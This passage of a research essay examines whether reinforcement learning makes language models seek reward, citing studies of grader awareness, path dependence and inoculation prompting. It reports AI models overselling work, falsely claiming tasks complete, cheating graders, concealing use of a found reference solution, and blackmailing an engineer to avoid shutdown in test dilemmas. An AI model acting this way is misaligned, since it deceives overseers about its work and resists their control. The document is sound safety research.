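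Simplicity therefore gives some reason to expect very diverse training to produce general aims, but it supports the aim of following the task at least as much as the aim of seeking reward. A model could also have both kinds of aim. Ngo and colleagues expect that models may learn several goals, some good and some bad, which interact in complicated ways. They imagine a model with the goals of being honest and making as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, its search for profitable plans is likely to find some that fit its idea but not ours.

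### Models that seek apparent success

Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes behaviour that fits this picture of a mixture. It draws mainly on long, difficult projects with two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and reports that they often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. The essay calls this apparent-success-seeking, which means trying to look as if one has performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives.

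In one case, Opus 4.5 was asked to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most functions but didn't make the program use them. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code, and the model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, a model set up some new machines with a script that printed error messages. The model reported that the job was done and didn't mention the errors.

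Instructions to be thorough helped only partly. One check let the model stop only after it had written that the task was complete, and the model sometimes wrote this when it was false. On some very hard tasks without a clean automatic grader, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

Redwood Research thinks this behaviour resembles reward-seeking but probably comes mostly from a mixture of motives that worked well in training. Redwood suspects the cause is how hard-to-check tasks are graded. If a grader penalises visible failures more than missing work, a model can earn more reward by silently skipping the parts most likely to go wrong. Neither character training nor inoculation prompting (telling a model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable) has solved the problem.

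The model's answers to direct questions support the idea of a mixture. When the author asked it directly whether it had followed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. A model with a single, consistent aim of appearing successful would have had a reason to lie. Two separate habits, writing flattering reports and answering direct questions truthfully, explain the admissions better, though a model that expected graders to punish outright lies might behave the same way.

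The essay describes one researcher's experience with unusually demanding projects, but other work has found similar behaviour. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies false success, in which an agent signals success although an automatic check shows that it failed. The overall rate of false success was 75.8% on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 in honest failures. On hard tasks they made 51, compared with 34 in honest failures, so they did not simply give up early. In its written reasoning, one model sometimes seemed to justify a claim of success instead of checking it.

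A model that falsely claims success may want to look successful, or it may believe that it has finished. Redwood Research gives two other explanations for models that do well only where someone can check their work. They may never have learned to do hard-to-check work well, because training gave them so little feedback on it, or they may not be trying very hard at it. Each explanation would require a different remedy. Better feedback would help a model that lacks the skill, but a model that aims to look successful might use it to become more convincing.

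Apparent-success-seeking is also hard to distinguish from reward-seeking when graders reward work that looks good. Researchers could separate them by giving a model an impossible task and credible evidence that the grader rewards admitting failure. A reward-seeking model should admit that it failed, while one that mainly aims to look successful might still oversell its work. A task-seeking model would also admit failure, whatever it believed about the grader, as long as the task included an honest report. To distinguish it from a reward-seeking model, researchers would also need to run the test with evidence that the grader rewards overselling.

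## Whether the model has any representation of reward to value

Language models don't receive their rewards as input, so any internal representation of a grader would have to come from pretraining, clues in the environments, or the updates to the weights. Some researchers think this makes a model unlikely to value reward. In 2026, Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they represent being graded.

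### How thoughts about reward could grow

Turner's 2022 essay, the source of the trash-collecting example, is about agents that learn through policy-gradient methods. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would also reliably choose reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. The main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends:

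1. On the way, the person thinks that it will be fun to see their friends, that the shop is nearby, and that it is time to take out a wallet.
2. The first bite triggers reward in the brain.
3. The brain works out which thoughts and decisions led to the reward and makes them likelier in similar situations. Turner calls this credit assignment.
4. Next time, the same thoughts come more easily. They are about friends, shops and pizza, and none of them is about reward.

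Now suppose the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Credit assignment would strengthen that thought, and after enough such evenings the person might care about reward for its own sake. But thoughts about where the shop is would also have helped, so they would grow stronger too. So a learner's values depend partly on what it was thinking about when the reward arrived. The same is true in the equations in *Physics of RL*, where the push towards reward-seeking is proportional to p(1 − p), which is zero if the model never thinks about reward.

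Turner later corrected the essay to say that reward can produce new thoughts as well as strengthen those that already occur, although Turner expects updates to build on what the network has already learned. For example, an animal that runs away from wolves can easily learn to run away from bears. So a model that never thinks about reward could still start to, though it would have much more to learn than a model that already reasons about graders.

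### Why selecting for reward is not enough

Turner rejects the argument that models should want reward because developers select for high reward. The same reasoning would imply that people mainly aim to pass on their genes, since evolution selected for that, and they don't. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward.

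Some theorems prove that certain learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume the agent explores everything. If a drug on the other side of the world brought enormous reward, such an algorithm would pass that value back step by step until the agent set off to find the drug. Real agents can't explore like this, because trying every action once would soon destroy them.

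One objection, made in a reply to the essay, is that incomplete exploration doesn't explain why an agent would learn to complete tasks rather than to get reward. That would happen only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. The objection is good when the model comes across graders' mistakes in training, but weaker when it never finds them.

In reply to the argument from task diversity, Turner says that varied training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities, and that valuing reward is only one possible motive for doing them.

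Another argument in the essay depends on which aims the agent acquires first. An agent that already cares about putting trash away can foresee that pressing its own reward button would change its values so that it no longer put trash away, which gives it a reason not to press the button.

The original essay was weakest, at least for language models, in explaining why an agent wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to reward" early in training and have that thought strengthened. Turner responded in 2022 by asking why an agent working in a blue room wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue". Neither thought seemed likely to occur to an untrained agent. But a language model has read about reinforcement learning before it attempts its first task. In 2025, Turner acknowledged that he had overlooked this, that training on human feedback may well strengthen thoughts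 about reward, and that we can only learn how often it does from evidence.

### Ringer's view from inside the model

Ringer describes how a model might experience training if it were conscious. The model never sees a reward. It wakes up in an environment with no memories, takes some actions, and suddenly falls unconscious. It then wakes up in another environment, again with no memories, but slightly more inclined to act in some ways than before.

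This makes it less surprising that the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. Training had selected behaviour that worked, without the coin acting as an incentive.

A commenter on Ringer's post pointed out that a dog's brain never receives the biscuit either. The biscuit goes to the stomach, and the brain gets signals from the tongue and nose that cause it to rewire itself. Yet dogs clearly want biscuits. A learner can therefore come to want something closely connected to its training signal without having access to the signal itself. But a dog can taste a biscuit and remember it, and the nearest equivalent for a language model is evidence in the environment, such as a message that all the tests have passed.

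Another commenter noted a further limit of the breeding comparison. Training moves in small steps, so it may never reach a model that would score very well if all similar models score badly. Ringer agreed that whether a model would score highly is a separate question from whether training is likely to produce it. A model that aimed at something close to reward would score highly, but the second question is open.

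Turner and Ringer show that training with reward does not automatically produce reward-seeking, but their arguments don't rule it out. If a model sometimes thinks about its grader and does better as a result, the process Turner describes will strengthen that thinking.

### Is reward a hard concept to learn?

Ngo took a related position in a short post that responded partly to Cotra's essay. Ngo expected reward to be a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and only distantly related to what a model observes. People, for example, care a lot about pain and pleasure, which they feel directly, but hardly at all about how their brains' reward centres connect to everything else. Ngo thought models might eventually learn to value reward, but only after becoming more capable than humans.

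Christiano wasn't persuaded, because training data are all an AI system ever observes, and reward seemed to him like another kind of data with a similarly central role. Ngo answered that reward is different because it isn't part of the text or video that a model receives while it acts. On this view, a model that wanted reward rather than something it can observe would be like a person who wanted to spread their genes rather than one who cared about their children.

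Christiano thought this was the wrong comparison, because a model will understand reward during training. He thought a better one would be between wanting children and wanting to leave a legacy. Many people want a legacy even though they will never observe it. He thought Ngo's argument was a good reason for not being certain that models will seek reward, but not for putting the chance below 50%. Cotra put the chance that a model would care about some version of reward at roughly 50%, and found it easy to imagine an AI asking how much reward an episode would get if developers trained on it.

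Another participant pointed out that when a model chooses an action, the reward for it doesn't exist yet, whereas a gold coin or a finish line may already be visible. Credit assignment is therefore likely to pick out the coin first. The commenter thought the most straightforward way for reward to become the main goal is for the model to base its decisions on an accurate prediction of reward before it relies on anything else.

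Some training algorithms do build such a prediction. They train a critic, which estimates the reward that an attempt will get, by minimising

$$\big(V(s)-R\big)^2 ,$$

where V(s) is the critic's estimate in situation s and R is the reward that follows. If 4 of 16 attempts at the median problem pass, the best single estimate before the attempt starts is 0.25. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions often share weights. A commenter on Ringer's post argued that the second part then gets all the information about reward that it needs. But information about reward isn't yet a motive to get it, and DeepSeek's group-based method has no critic.

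Turner and Christiano also disagreed about what humans can tell us. Human brains seem to use reinforcement learning, but people care about much more than the signals that train them. Let H be the hypothesis that reinforcement learning usually produces agents that value reward, and let E be the observation that people care about the outside world. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}{P(H\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{not }H)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}{P(E\mid H)} .$$

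Christiano thought E would be likely even if H were true, because evolution favoured animals that pursued things in the world and could have added other mechanisms to produce them. If P(E | H) is 0.8, the last factor is at most 1.25, and someone who started out 50% confident in H should remain at least 44% confident. Turner put P(E | H) at about 0.2, so the factor could be as high as 5 and confidence in H could fall from 50% to 17%. Someone asked whether a person who cared only about the good feelings of being a parent would die for their children. Turner accepted this as a good counterpoint, since it suggests that evolution did favour caring about the children themselves.

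Current language models can explain what a reward model is, so they clearly have the concept of reward, and that part of the debate has become less important. Ngo's observation that they don't see the reward while they act is still true, but how much this matters depends on what they see instead.

### How a model's input affects what it aims at

Some agents do receive their rewards as input. RL², a method that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and OpenAI published in 2016, gives a network with memory its current observation, its last action and the reward for that action. The network keeps its memory over several attempts at one task, and its memory is cleared before it starts another. Wang and colleagues at DeepMind tested much the same idea that year. After training, their network could learn new tasks from the rewards it received, even though its weights no longer changed.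 Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because training teaches the network a way of learning.

A small invented game shows why variety matters for such agents. There are two buttons. One gives a point 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and each game lasts ten presses. If the left button is always the good one, an agent can learn to press left, score 9 points on average, and ignore its reward input. If the good button changes at random from game to game, an agent that ignores its rewards averages only 5. Suppose that it instead presses the same button again after getting a point and switches after getting nothing. Whichever button it has just pressed, its next press is on the good button 90% of the time, so it averages

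$$0.5 + 9\,(0.9\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.1)=7.88 .$$

In this design, training on many different tasks teaches a network to use reward, because only the reward input shows which button to press.

In DeepMind's XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world from 2021, each agent instead received a description of its current goal, such as being near a purple cube, and got reward while the goal was met. The equivalent in the button game would be telling the agent which button is good. The agent could then score 9 points from the start by following the description, and would learn nothing more from its past rewards. Training on thousands of different goals would make it more important to read the description carefully, without making it more useful to think about reward.

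Language models usually receive neither a score nor the exact rule for calculating it. They get instructions, which are much like a stated goal but are sometimes incomplete or wrong. If the instructions name the good button in 98% of games and the bad one in the rest, a model that follows them averages 8.84 points. Knowing exactly how each game is scored would add only 0.16 points, and a model can learn some of this from pretraining.

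| Design | Information about reward in the input | Easiest aim that works on every task | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² and similar agents | Past rewards | Raise the number it receives | Follows a false number |
| XLand agents | The current goal | Achieve the stated goal | Follows a goal that someone has misstated |
| Language models | Instructions, sometimes test results | Do what the instructions ask | Fills a gap with a wrong guess about the user or the grader |

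These differences also occur within the training of a single language model. A programming agent that runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again is in nearly the same position as an RL² agent, whereas in a chat environment the model sees only the user's message. Training on many programming tasks with visible tests could therefore teach a model to pursue test results, while adding more varied conversations could mainly make it better at working out what users want.

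### Signs of grader awareness in Claude models

Researchers can look for representations of a grader in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes preliminary evidence of this kind. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Early in training, versions of the model also wrote guesses about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to match.

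A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, so the 5% figure does not measure how often the model was seeking reward. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour but considers the trend worth watching. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than the methods justify. One reason is that most of the evaluators were from the same family as the model they were judging, so they may share its assumptions.

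Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a much more detailed study, limited to coding environments. Anthropic's staff first classified the environments as having a high or low risk of "grader hacking", which means exploiting a model-based grader to get more reward. They then sampled 50 tokens from the model's side of each transcript and used a natural language autoencoder to translate the activations into short descriptions. A Claude model used the descriptions and the transcript to judge whether the model being studied was aware of a grader without saying so. It classified this awareness as "nominal" if the model only noted that a grader existed, or "exploitative" if the model considered how the grader would interpret an action.

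Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there. This is consistent with the model having learned where thinking about its grader helps. If it had a single aim of pleasing graders, some signs of that aim should appear in the low-risk environments too, although the aim may require little thought there if doing the task properly is the surest way to score.

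The autoencoder sometimes invents things. If it described a grader by mistake on one token in 1,000, about 4.9% of transcripts would contain at least one such mistake among their 50 tokens. Random errors, however, would be about as common in both groups of environments. Anthropic also checked the results with a second method. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of two prompts, one stating only that the assistant is writing code and the other adding that it is in training and will be graded. The difference between them gives a direction v. They then calculated how closely the activations h from a real transcript point in this direction:

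$$\text{score}=\frac{(h-\bar h)\cdot v}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

where h̄ is the average of all the activations they collected. A score near 1 means that the activations point almost exactly along v, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated to it. Scores were higher in the high-risk environments. Within these environments, they were also higher for the transcripts in which the first method had found grader awareness. A third method, which tries to break activations down into separate concepts, found nothing usable.

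Højmark and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the model represents more and less hackable environments differently. But the measurements don't establish that the model had any concept of how exploitable an environment was, because Anthropic itself classified the environments by risk and the tools tested for awareness of being graded.

Grader awareness increased over training, mainly in the high-risk environments, and nominal awareness grew more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor searched the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines that weren't in the task, which might be another sign that the model was imagining a grader. Such references also became more common, but the monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder did. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of the apparent awareness.

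### What happened when researchers weakened the representation

A representation could be present without affecting the model's behavior. To test for an effect, Anthropic used steering to weaken three directions related to grading in the model's activations while it worked on tasks from the high-risk environments. The steering was weak enough that output quality hardly suffered. The researchers also made a control direction from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

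The model then became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. The part of its reward that depended on such behaviour also fell, and it fell most with the direction most specific to exploiting a model that acts as judge. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward. But the effects were mostly on how the model presented its work. The researchers noticed little change in the content of its solutions, though they did not measure this.

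The model showed little grader awareness in transcripts of real work inside Anthropic. To test whether this explained differences in its behaviour, the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became less common and reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the training prompts must therefore encourage the same habits.

The study used a version of the model that differs from the final one in important ways, so the effects may not be the same size in the final model. However, Anthropic never used the scores from its internal monitors directly as a training signal. If it had, training might have made the model's awareness harder for the monitors to detect.

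### From representing a grader to valuing its approval

A model represents a grader if its activations contain information about being graded. It uses that representation if changing it would change what the model does. It values the grader's approval if it chooses actions to get approval, even at the expense of other goals it might have. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the next.

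In one case from the Fable and Mythos card, someone had written the beginning of a harmful reply on the model's behalf. The model continued it briefly, then stopped and refused. It wrote nothing about a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly suggested that it suspected one. This is evidence that the model represented the possibility of a test, but Anthropic could not determine whether the suspicion contributed to the refusal.

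The steering experiment is good evidence that the model uses the representation, but it doesn't establish what the model values. A task-seeking model might treat the likely presence of a grader as a clue to what its developers want, and so explain its decisions more carefully. Or training might have created a narrow habit of announcing good conduct in anything that looks like a graded coding task. In either case, weakening the representation would make the behaviour less common, just as it would in a model that valued approval.

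Another transcript comes closer to showing a motive. A coding agent found the reference solution in the history of the files it was working on, and nothing in the task forbade looking at it. The agent made a choice that matched the reference, justified it as ordinary engineering, and didn't mention the reference in its final report. According to the autoencoder's output, the agent's reasoning had to look like good practice and not just like matching the grader. A model that wanted approval might do this, but this is a single transcript, and the description of the motive comes from the autoencoder, whose descriptions are sometimes made up.

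Anthropic suggests strengthening the representation to see whether the model exploits its graders more. This would test whether awareness of a grader encourages cheating, but it wouldn't show that the model values approval, because graded settings might just trigger habits of cheating. To test for valuing approval, researchers have to change what the model believes its grader rewards and see whether its choices change to match, as some behavioural experiments do.

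Cotra's *Appendices* describes how sceptics could show that training leaves a useful ability unused. For example, they could first show that a pretrained model can recognise the colour red. They would then reward the model whenever it approaches a red object, and correctly predict that it will do some other specific thing instead, such as approach purple objects. Cotra thought most people would expect such results to be very hard to produce. For reward-seeking, the ability would be predicting what a grader wants.

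Anthropic's results are closer to what Cotra would expect, since the model's awareness of graders grew in environments where that awareness seems to have helped. But the researchers did not compare training on a few kinds of task with training on many, so the growth could have come from more practice on the same kinds of coding task.

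## How the order of learning affects which aims survive

Two models can train on the same tasks with the same rewards and still end up with different aims because they learned things in a different order. Researchers call this path dependence, which Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If language models are strongly path-dependent, an early habit of doing tasks properly might survive even if later training on varied tasks slightly favours reward-seeking.

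### The same problems in two orders

Suppose a developer has 1,000 coding problems. Half have hidden tests. In the other half, the model can read the test file, so it can pass with a function that stores the expected answers instead of computing them. At the start, 1% of the model's attempts include reasoning about the tests.

A skill-first copy of the model trains on the hidden tests first and learns to write correct functions. When it reaches the readable tests, its ordinary attempts earn an average reward of 0.98, and attempts that exploit the tests earn 0.99. An exploit-first copy starts with the readable tests, when its ordinary attempts earn only 0.2 and attempts that exploit the tests earn 0.8.

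In the equations from *Physics of RL*, the push towards reward-seeking is proportional to this gap, which is 0.01 for the skill-first copy and 0.6 for the exploit-first copy. If the gaps stayed constant, reward-seeking would take about 10,800 units of training time to reach half of all attempts in the skill-first copy and about 180 in the exploit-first copy.

The exploit-first copy's gap would shrink as it learned to code, but by then it might think about the tests most of the time. Stored answers stop working on the hidden tests, but thinking about the tests can still lead the copy to a correct function, so this habit can outlast the exploits that created it.

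Developers often mix tasks instead of presenting them in sequence like this. But some order remains, because models learn easy things before hard ones and pretraining comes first.

### What could protect an early aim

The skill-first copy keeps its aim mainly because training changes a model little once it earns high reward. Under DeepSeek's method, a group of 16 attempts that all pass doesn't change the weights. A model that passes 98% of the time will pass all 16 attempts on about 72% of problems, and one that passes 99.9% of the time will do so on about 98%. Hebbar and Hubinger describe this as early features "killing gradients", meaning that they remove the updates that would otherwise build another way of doing the same job.

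This protection works when the tests are easy to cheat but still accept honest solutions. It fails on the faulty median test, which rejects every correct function no matter how skilled the model is.

An aim can also last because the model never tries the alternative. Training strengthens only behaviour that occurs, as Turner emphasises in his account of reinforcement. A participant in a discussion of shard theory (the view that training builds many motives, each active in particular contexts) gave the example of AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft. If a glitch in the game gave a million points for one exact sequence of 300 actions, a model that took each correct action with a probability of 0.9 would complete the sequence about once in 50 trillion attempts.

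More training doesn't necessarily lead a model to discover an exploit, because the model tries fewer new things as it settles into what works. If the chance of finding an exploit stays at 1 in 10,000 per attempt, the model will almost certainly find it within 100,000 attempts. But if that chance falls by 1% after every attempt, the probability of ever finding it is at most about 1%.

A language model can find some exploits by reasoning rather than by chance, and using an exploit once is sometimes enough for training to start reinforcing the behaviour. Cotra argues in the *Appendices* that if the hypothetical model Alex tampered with its reward even as an experiment, the reward would immediately strengthen whatever inclination led it to try. People might later discover and penalise the tampering, but Cotra doubts that this would fully reverse the inclination.

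### Avoiding experiences that would change one's aims

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggested in the comments on Turner's essay that an agent could protect its aims more deliberately. Early in training, completing the task and getting reward nearly always go together. An agent might come to want either or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. If it comes to want mainly to complete tasks, and then becomes intelligent enough to understand its situation, it could avoid cases where reward and the task conflict, because they might change what it wants. Byrnes compares this to a person who stays away from addictive drugs. Turner's trash-collecting agent similarly had a reason not to press its own reward button.

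This answers the objection that a task-completing aim could survive only if reward matched the task perfectly, because the agent only needs to avoid situations where the two differ. But another commenter replied that this is less plausible if small mismatches are everywhere. A model that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the rater will like most, so it may be unable to avoid the mismatches. Byrnes answered that a slightly higher reward doesn't always decide the outcome, since training methods often include other pressures, such as penalties on complexity.

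Another question in the same discussion was what an agent that likes raspberries should do if it expects a large reward for eating blueberries. On Byrnes's account, it should avoid the blueberries so that it doesn't start to like them, but on the usual account of scheming, it should eat them so that training doesn't change its liking for raspberries. Byrnes thought the answer depends on the algorithm. Avoiding the blueberries makes sense for an agent that plans ahead and keeps learning while it acts, as people do, whereas eating them makes sense if training updates the whole system after each episode, which is more like evolution.

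Most reinforcement learning for language models is closer to the second kind. The training software also chooses the tasks, so a model can't avoid a faulty problem. It can only avoid exploiting the fault, and it has to do so very reliably. If a model exploits the fault in 1% of its attempts, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one exploit. On the faulty median problem, a single exploit alongside 15 correct functions would have an advantage of about 0.94, and the update would make further exploits more likely.

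Byrnes did not offer any of this as a way to make AI safe. An agent that can protect a good aim can also protect a bad one, and Byrnes worried that agents might lock in their values before those values matched what their designers wanted.

### High and low path dependence

How much these protections matter depends on how strongly the course of training affects the final model. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) distinguishes between high and low path dependence. When path dependence is high, different training runs can produce very different models, and predicting the result requires following the steps of training. When it is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

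The evidence is mixed on whether the path a model takes through training affects what it finally learns. When researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, many times on the same data, some copies behaved very differently on new tasks. Reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can also succeed or fail by chance. But some small networks trained on arithmetic find only poor solutions for a long time and then reliably arrive at the exact algorithm, a phenomenon called grokking. Other research found that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, reaches a given solution about as often as that solution appears among randomly drawn networks that fit the data.

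Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought high path dependence was also plausible. His later post with Hebbar took no side, and a commenter on it argued that the answer probably varies between training processes. Another commenter expected path dependence to matter most where a model's behaviour affects its own training data. That happens in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts, but not in ordinary pretraining. The exploit-first copy is an example, since each exploit it tries makes more exploits likely in its later data.

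Hubinger considers it very unlikely that a model's aims would perfectly match a complex intended goal before the model understood its training. If they did, the model would gain nothing by changing them. Improving aims and improving knowledge of the world both bring diminishing returns, so training should improve them together. If either comes first, it is probably knowledge, because learning about the world accounts for most of the early improvement. Developers also use far more computation for pretraining, which mostly teaches knowledge, than for the fine-tuning that shapes aims.

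This argument is about scheming and doesn't transfer directly to reward-seeking. Hubinger thinks a model is fairly unlikely to care literally about its reward signal, because the signal is complicated to specify in terms of the things a model deals with, such as people. A model can also know about graders without often thinking about them. Both copies in the coding example had presumably read about unit tests but thought about them in only 1% of attempts. So a language model can still learn the skill first, although developers can't assume it knows nothing about graders while learning it.

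### Could a strategy that earns less survive?

In the *Appendices*, Cotra considers a hopeful version of path dependence, in which evaluators catch and penalise Alex's clumsy attempts to cheat while Alex is still weak. Alex might then develop a general dislike of clever hacks, just as children who learn not to steal usually grow into adults who don't steal even when they could get away with it.

Cotra sees no particular reason to expect that Alex would learn to dislike hacks, since many other attitudes, such as curiosity or a dislike of repetition, also go along with early success. Even if Alex did come to dislike hacks, Cotra doubts that this would survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. In Cotra's view, anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a specific way in which gradient descent reliably falls short of the best strategy.

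One commenter on Cotra's essay replied that many human wishes, such as that the model not harm people or make evaluators predictably unhappy, almost never conflict with reward during training, because violating them loses reward nearly every time. These wishes are simple and consistent, so a model should learn them early and give them a lot of weight. Once it reliably did what people wanted, the pressure to value reward itself would be very weak, because human wishes and reward would conflict mainly in rare accidents, such as an operator reversing the reward by mistake.

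Cotra answered that the pressure is continuous, because in almost every complex episode a model could do a little better by thinking about reward and being slightly less than forthright, for example by playing down a small flaw in its work. The commenter found this convincing but suggested that a model might learn each trick separately instead of deriving them all from a desire for reward. The commenter added that even if the model did learn to reason about reward, this might become only one motive among several. Cotra agreed that the psychology of such models would probably be messy, but expected motives tied to the final reward to prevail over honesty wherever the two conflicted.

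The participant who described the AlphaStar glitch made a different objection to arguments like Cotra's. Agents often fail to get the most reward possible even in training. They die in video games and miss tricks that experts use, so training may not find a strategy even if it would earn more reward. This participant put the chance that agents end up making decisions mainly based on something very close to reward at 2–5%, but the chance that they care about reward at least somewhat at about 60%.

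Theory offers some support for the idea that a strategy can survive while earning less. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shape what models learn, discusses a theory of Bayesian inference in which a simpler, less accurate solution is sometimes preferable to a more accurate but complex one. In the standard approximation from that theory, the favoured solution is the one with the lowest value of

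$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error and λ measures complexity. Suppose the simpler solution has an average error that is 0.001 higher and a complexity that is 10 lower. It wins until n reaches about 117,000, after which the more accurate solution takes over. The theory isn't about reinforcement learning, so these numbers can't be applied to Alex. But they illustrate how a small, steady disadvantage can be harmless for a long time and then become decisive. They also leave open which aim is the simpler one.

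Cotra and the commenter discussed a test relevant to this disagreement. Researchers would train a model to pursue red things, then reward it for pursuing blue things, and see whether it still pursued red ones. Cotra said that a lasting preference for red would make it more plausible that a model could stay honest when dishonesty earned more reward, although sceptics might not accept the test as fair. The commenter thought it would be closer to the real situation to keep the same kinds of task throughout, with a few of them rewarding the second aim more than the first.

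### Starting points that lasted through training

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether a model's starting point still matters after reinforcement learning. They studied why Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that this happened mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. In unfamiliar settings where the model had to use tools, it seemed to fall back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in stories.

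Researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large collection of such documents.

To see whether such gains last, the team prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

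- The baseline version learned from ordinary examples of chat and agent work.
- Another version read the constitutional documents first and then learned from the same examples.
- The other two also read the documents, but then learned from high-quality examples about avoiding harm or about the model's own values.

All four then went through reinforcement learning on the same set of environments, which rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that had read the documents kept their advantage on alignment tests. The same rewards therefore produced different models, depending on what each had learned beforehand.

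This is good evidence of path dependence over the length of training tested. It is weaker evidence about whether good aims can survive a grader that rewards bad behavior, because the environments rewarded harmlessness and so pushed the models in the direction the documents had already moved them. Kutasov and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

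The team's other experiments suggest that the reasons a model learns matter as well as the actions. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined to misbehave in dilemmas much like the test, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included careful ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%, and with a larger set it fell to about 1%. The team got the same result with a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which users faced the dilemmas and the model only gave advice. The quality of the reasoning mattered in that dataset too, as the rate was 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better.

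This difference could matter if a model later encounters graders it can exploit. Learning only to decline a particular kind of temptation gives a model little guidance when it finds a test file it can read. A model that has learned why deception is wrong might apply that reasoning to the test file, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test this.

### The same reward in a different frame

Developers can also change what a reward teaches by changing the prompt, as in inoculation prompting. If the prompt gives a model permission to exploit the grader, its instructions allow it to store the ten expected answers. Developers hope that rewarding the model for this won't teach it to cheat without permission.

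In the update rule, the situation s now includes the permission, so this hope depends on how clearly the model separates prompts with permission from prompts without it. Suppose a model exploits the tests in 1% of attempts, and training raises the log-odds of exploiting them with permission by 5, which takes the rate to 60%. If only a fifth of that increase carries over to prompts without permission, the rate on those prompts rises to about 2.7%. If four-fifths carries over, it rises to about 36%.

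Kutasov and colleagues found something like the reverse when they placed an instruction to be ruthless before responses in which the model behaved well. The instruction alone makes misbehaviour more common, but training on good responses that followed it reduced misbehaviour more than training on good responses without it. A model seems to learn more about its character from examples of behaving well despite a bad instruction than from examples of behaving well when asked.

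An inoculation prompt that permits a model to exploit its grader also makes the model think about the grader. If this helps the model earn reward, training strengthens the habit. Inoculation could therefore prevent a model from seeing itself as a cheat but encourage reward-seeking by making it more attentive to what its graders reward.

Bad behaviour may also become harder to find. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide this misalignment until something in the context triggers it. A model could then pass ordinary tests and misbehave when the prompt resembles its training. Permission to exploit the grader might act as a trigger, and so might anything that looks enough like a graded coding task.

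### Good aims that stay in one setting

An aim learned early can protect a model only in situations where that aim is active. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This seems to conflict with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, but their experiments include similar failures. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving the model's results on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself. The broad gains came from methods the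 researchers chose because they generalised well, whereas Lindsey's remark is about what usually happens.

If good aims often stay in the setting where the model learned them, the hopeful account of path dependence is much weaker. A model might learn honesty in conversation and then train on coding tasks where that aim hardly affects its decisions. Reward-seeking would then have to compete only with the model's existing coding habits, rather than displace honesty, much as it does in the exploit-first copy.

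### When more tasks erase the starting point

Whether training on varied tasks overcomes an early aim depends first on whether the added tasks push the model in a consistent direction. The theorem from Cheng and colleagues, that shifts in log-odds from different tasks add up, roughly illustrates this. Suppose two models start out seeking reward in 1% and 0.01% of attempts, and each environment where reward-seeking increases reward raises the log-odds of that behavior by 0.5.

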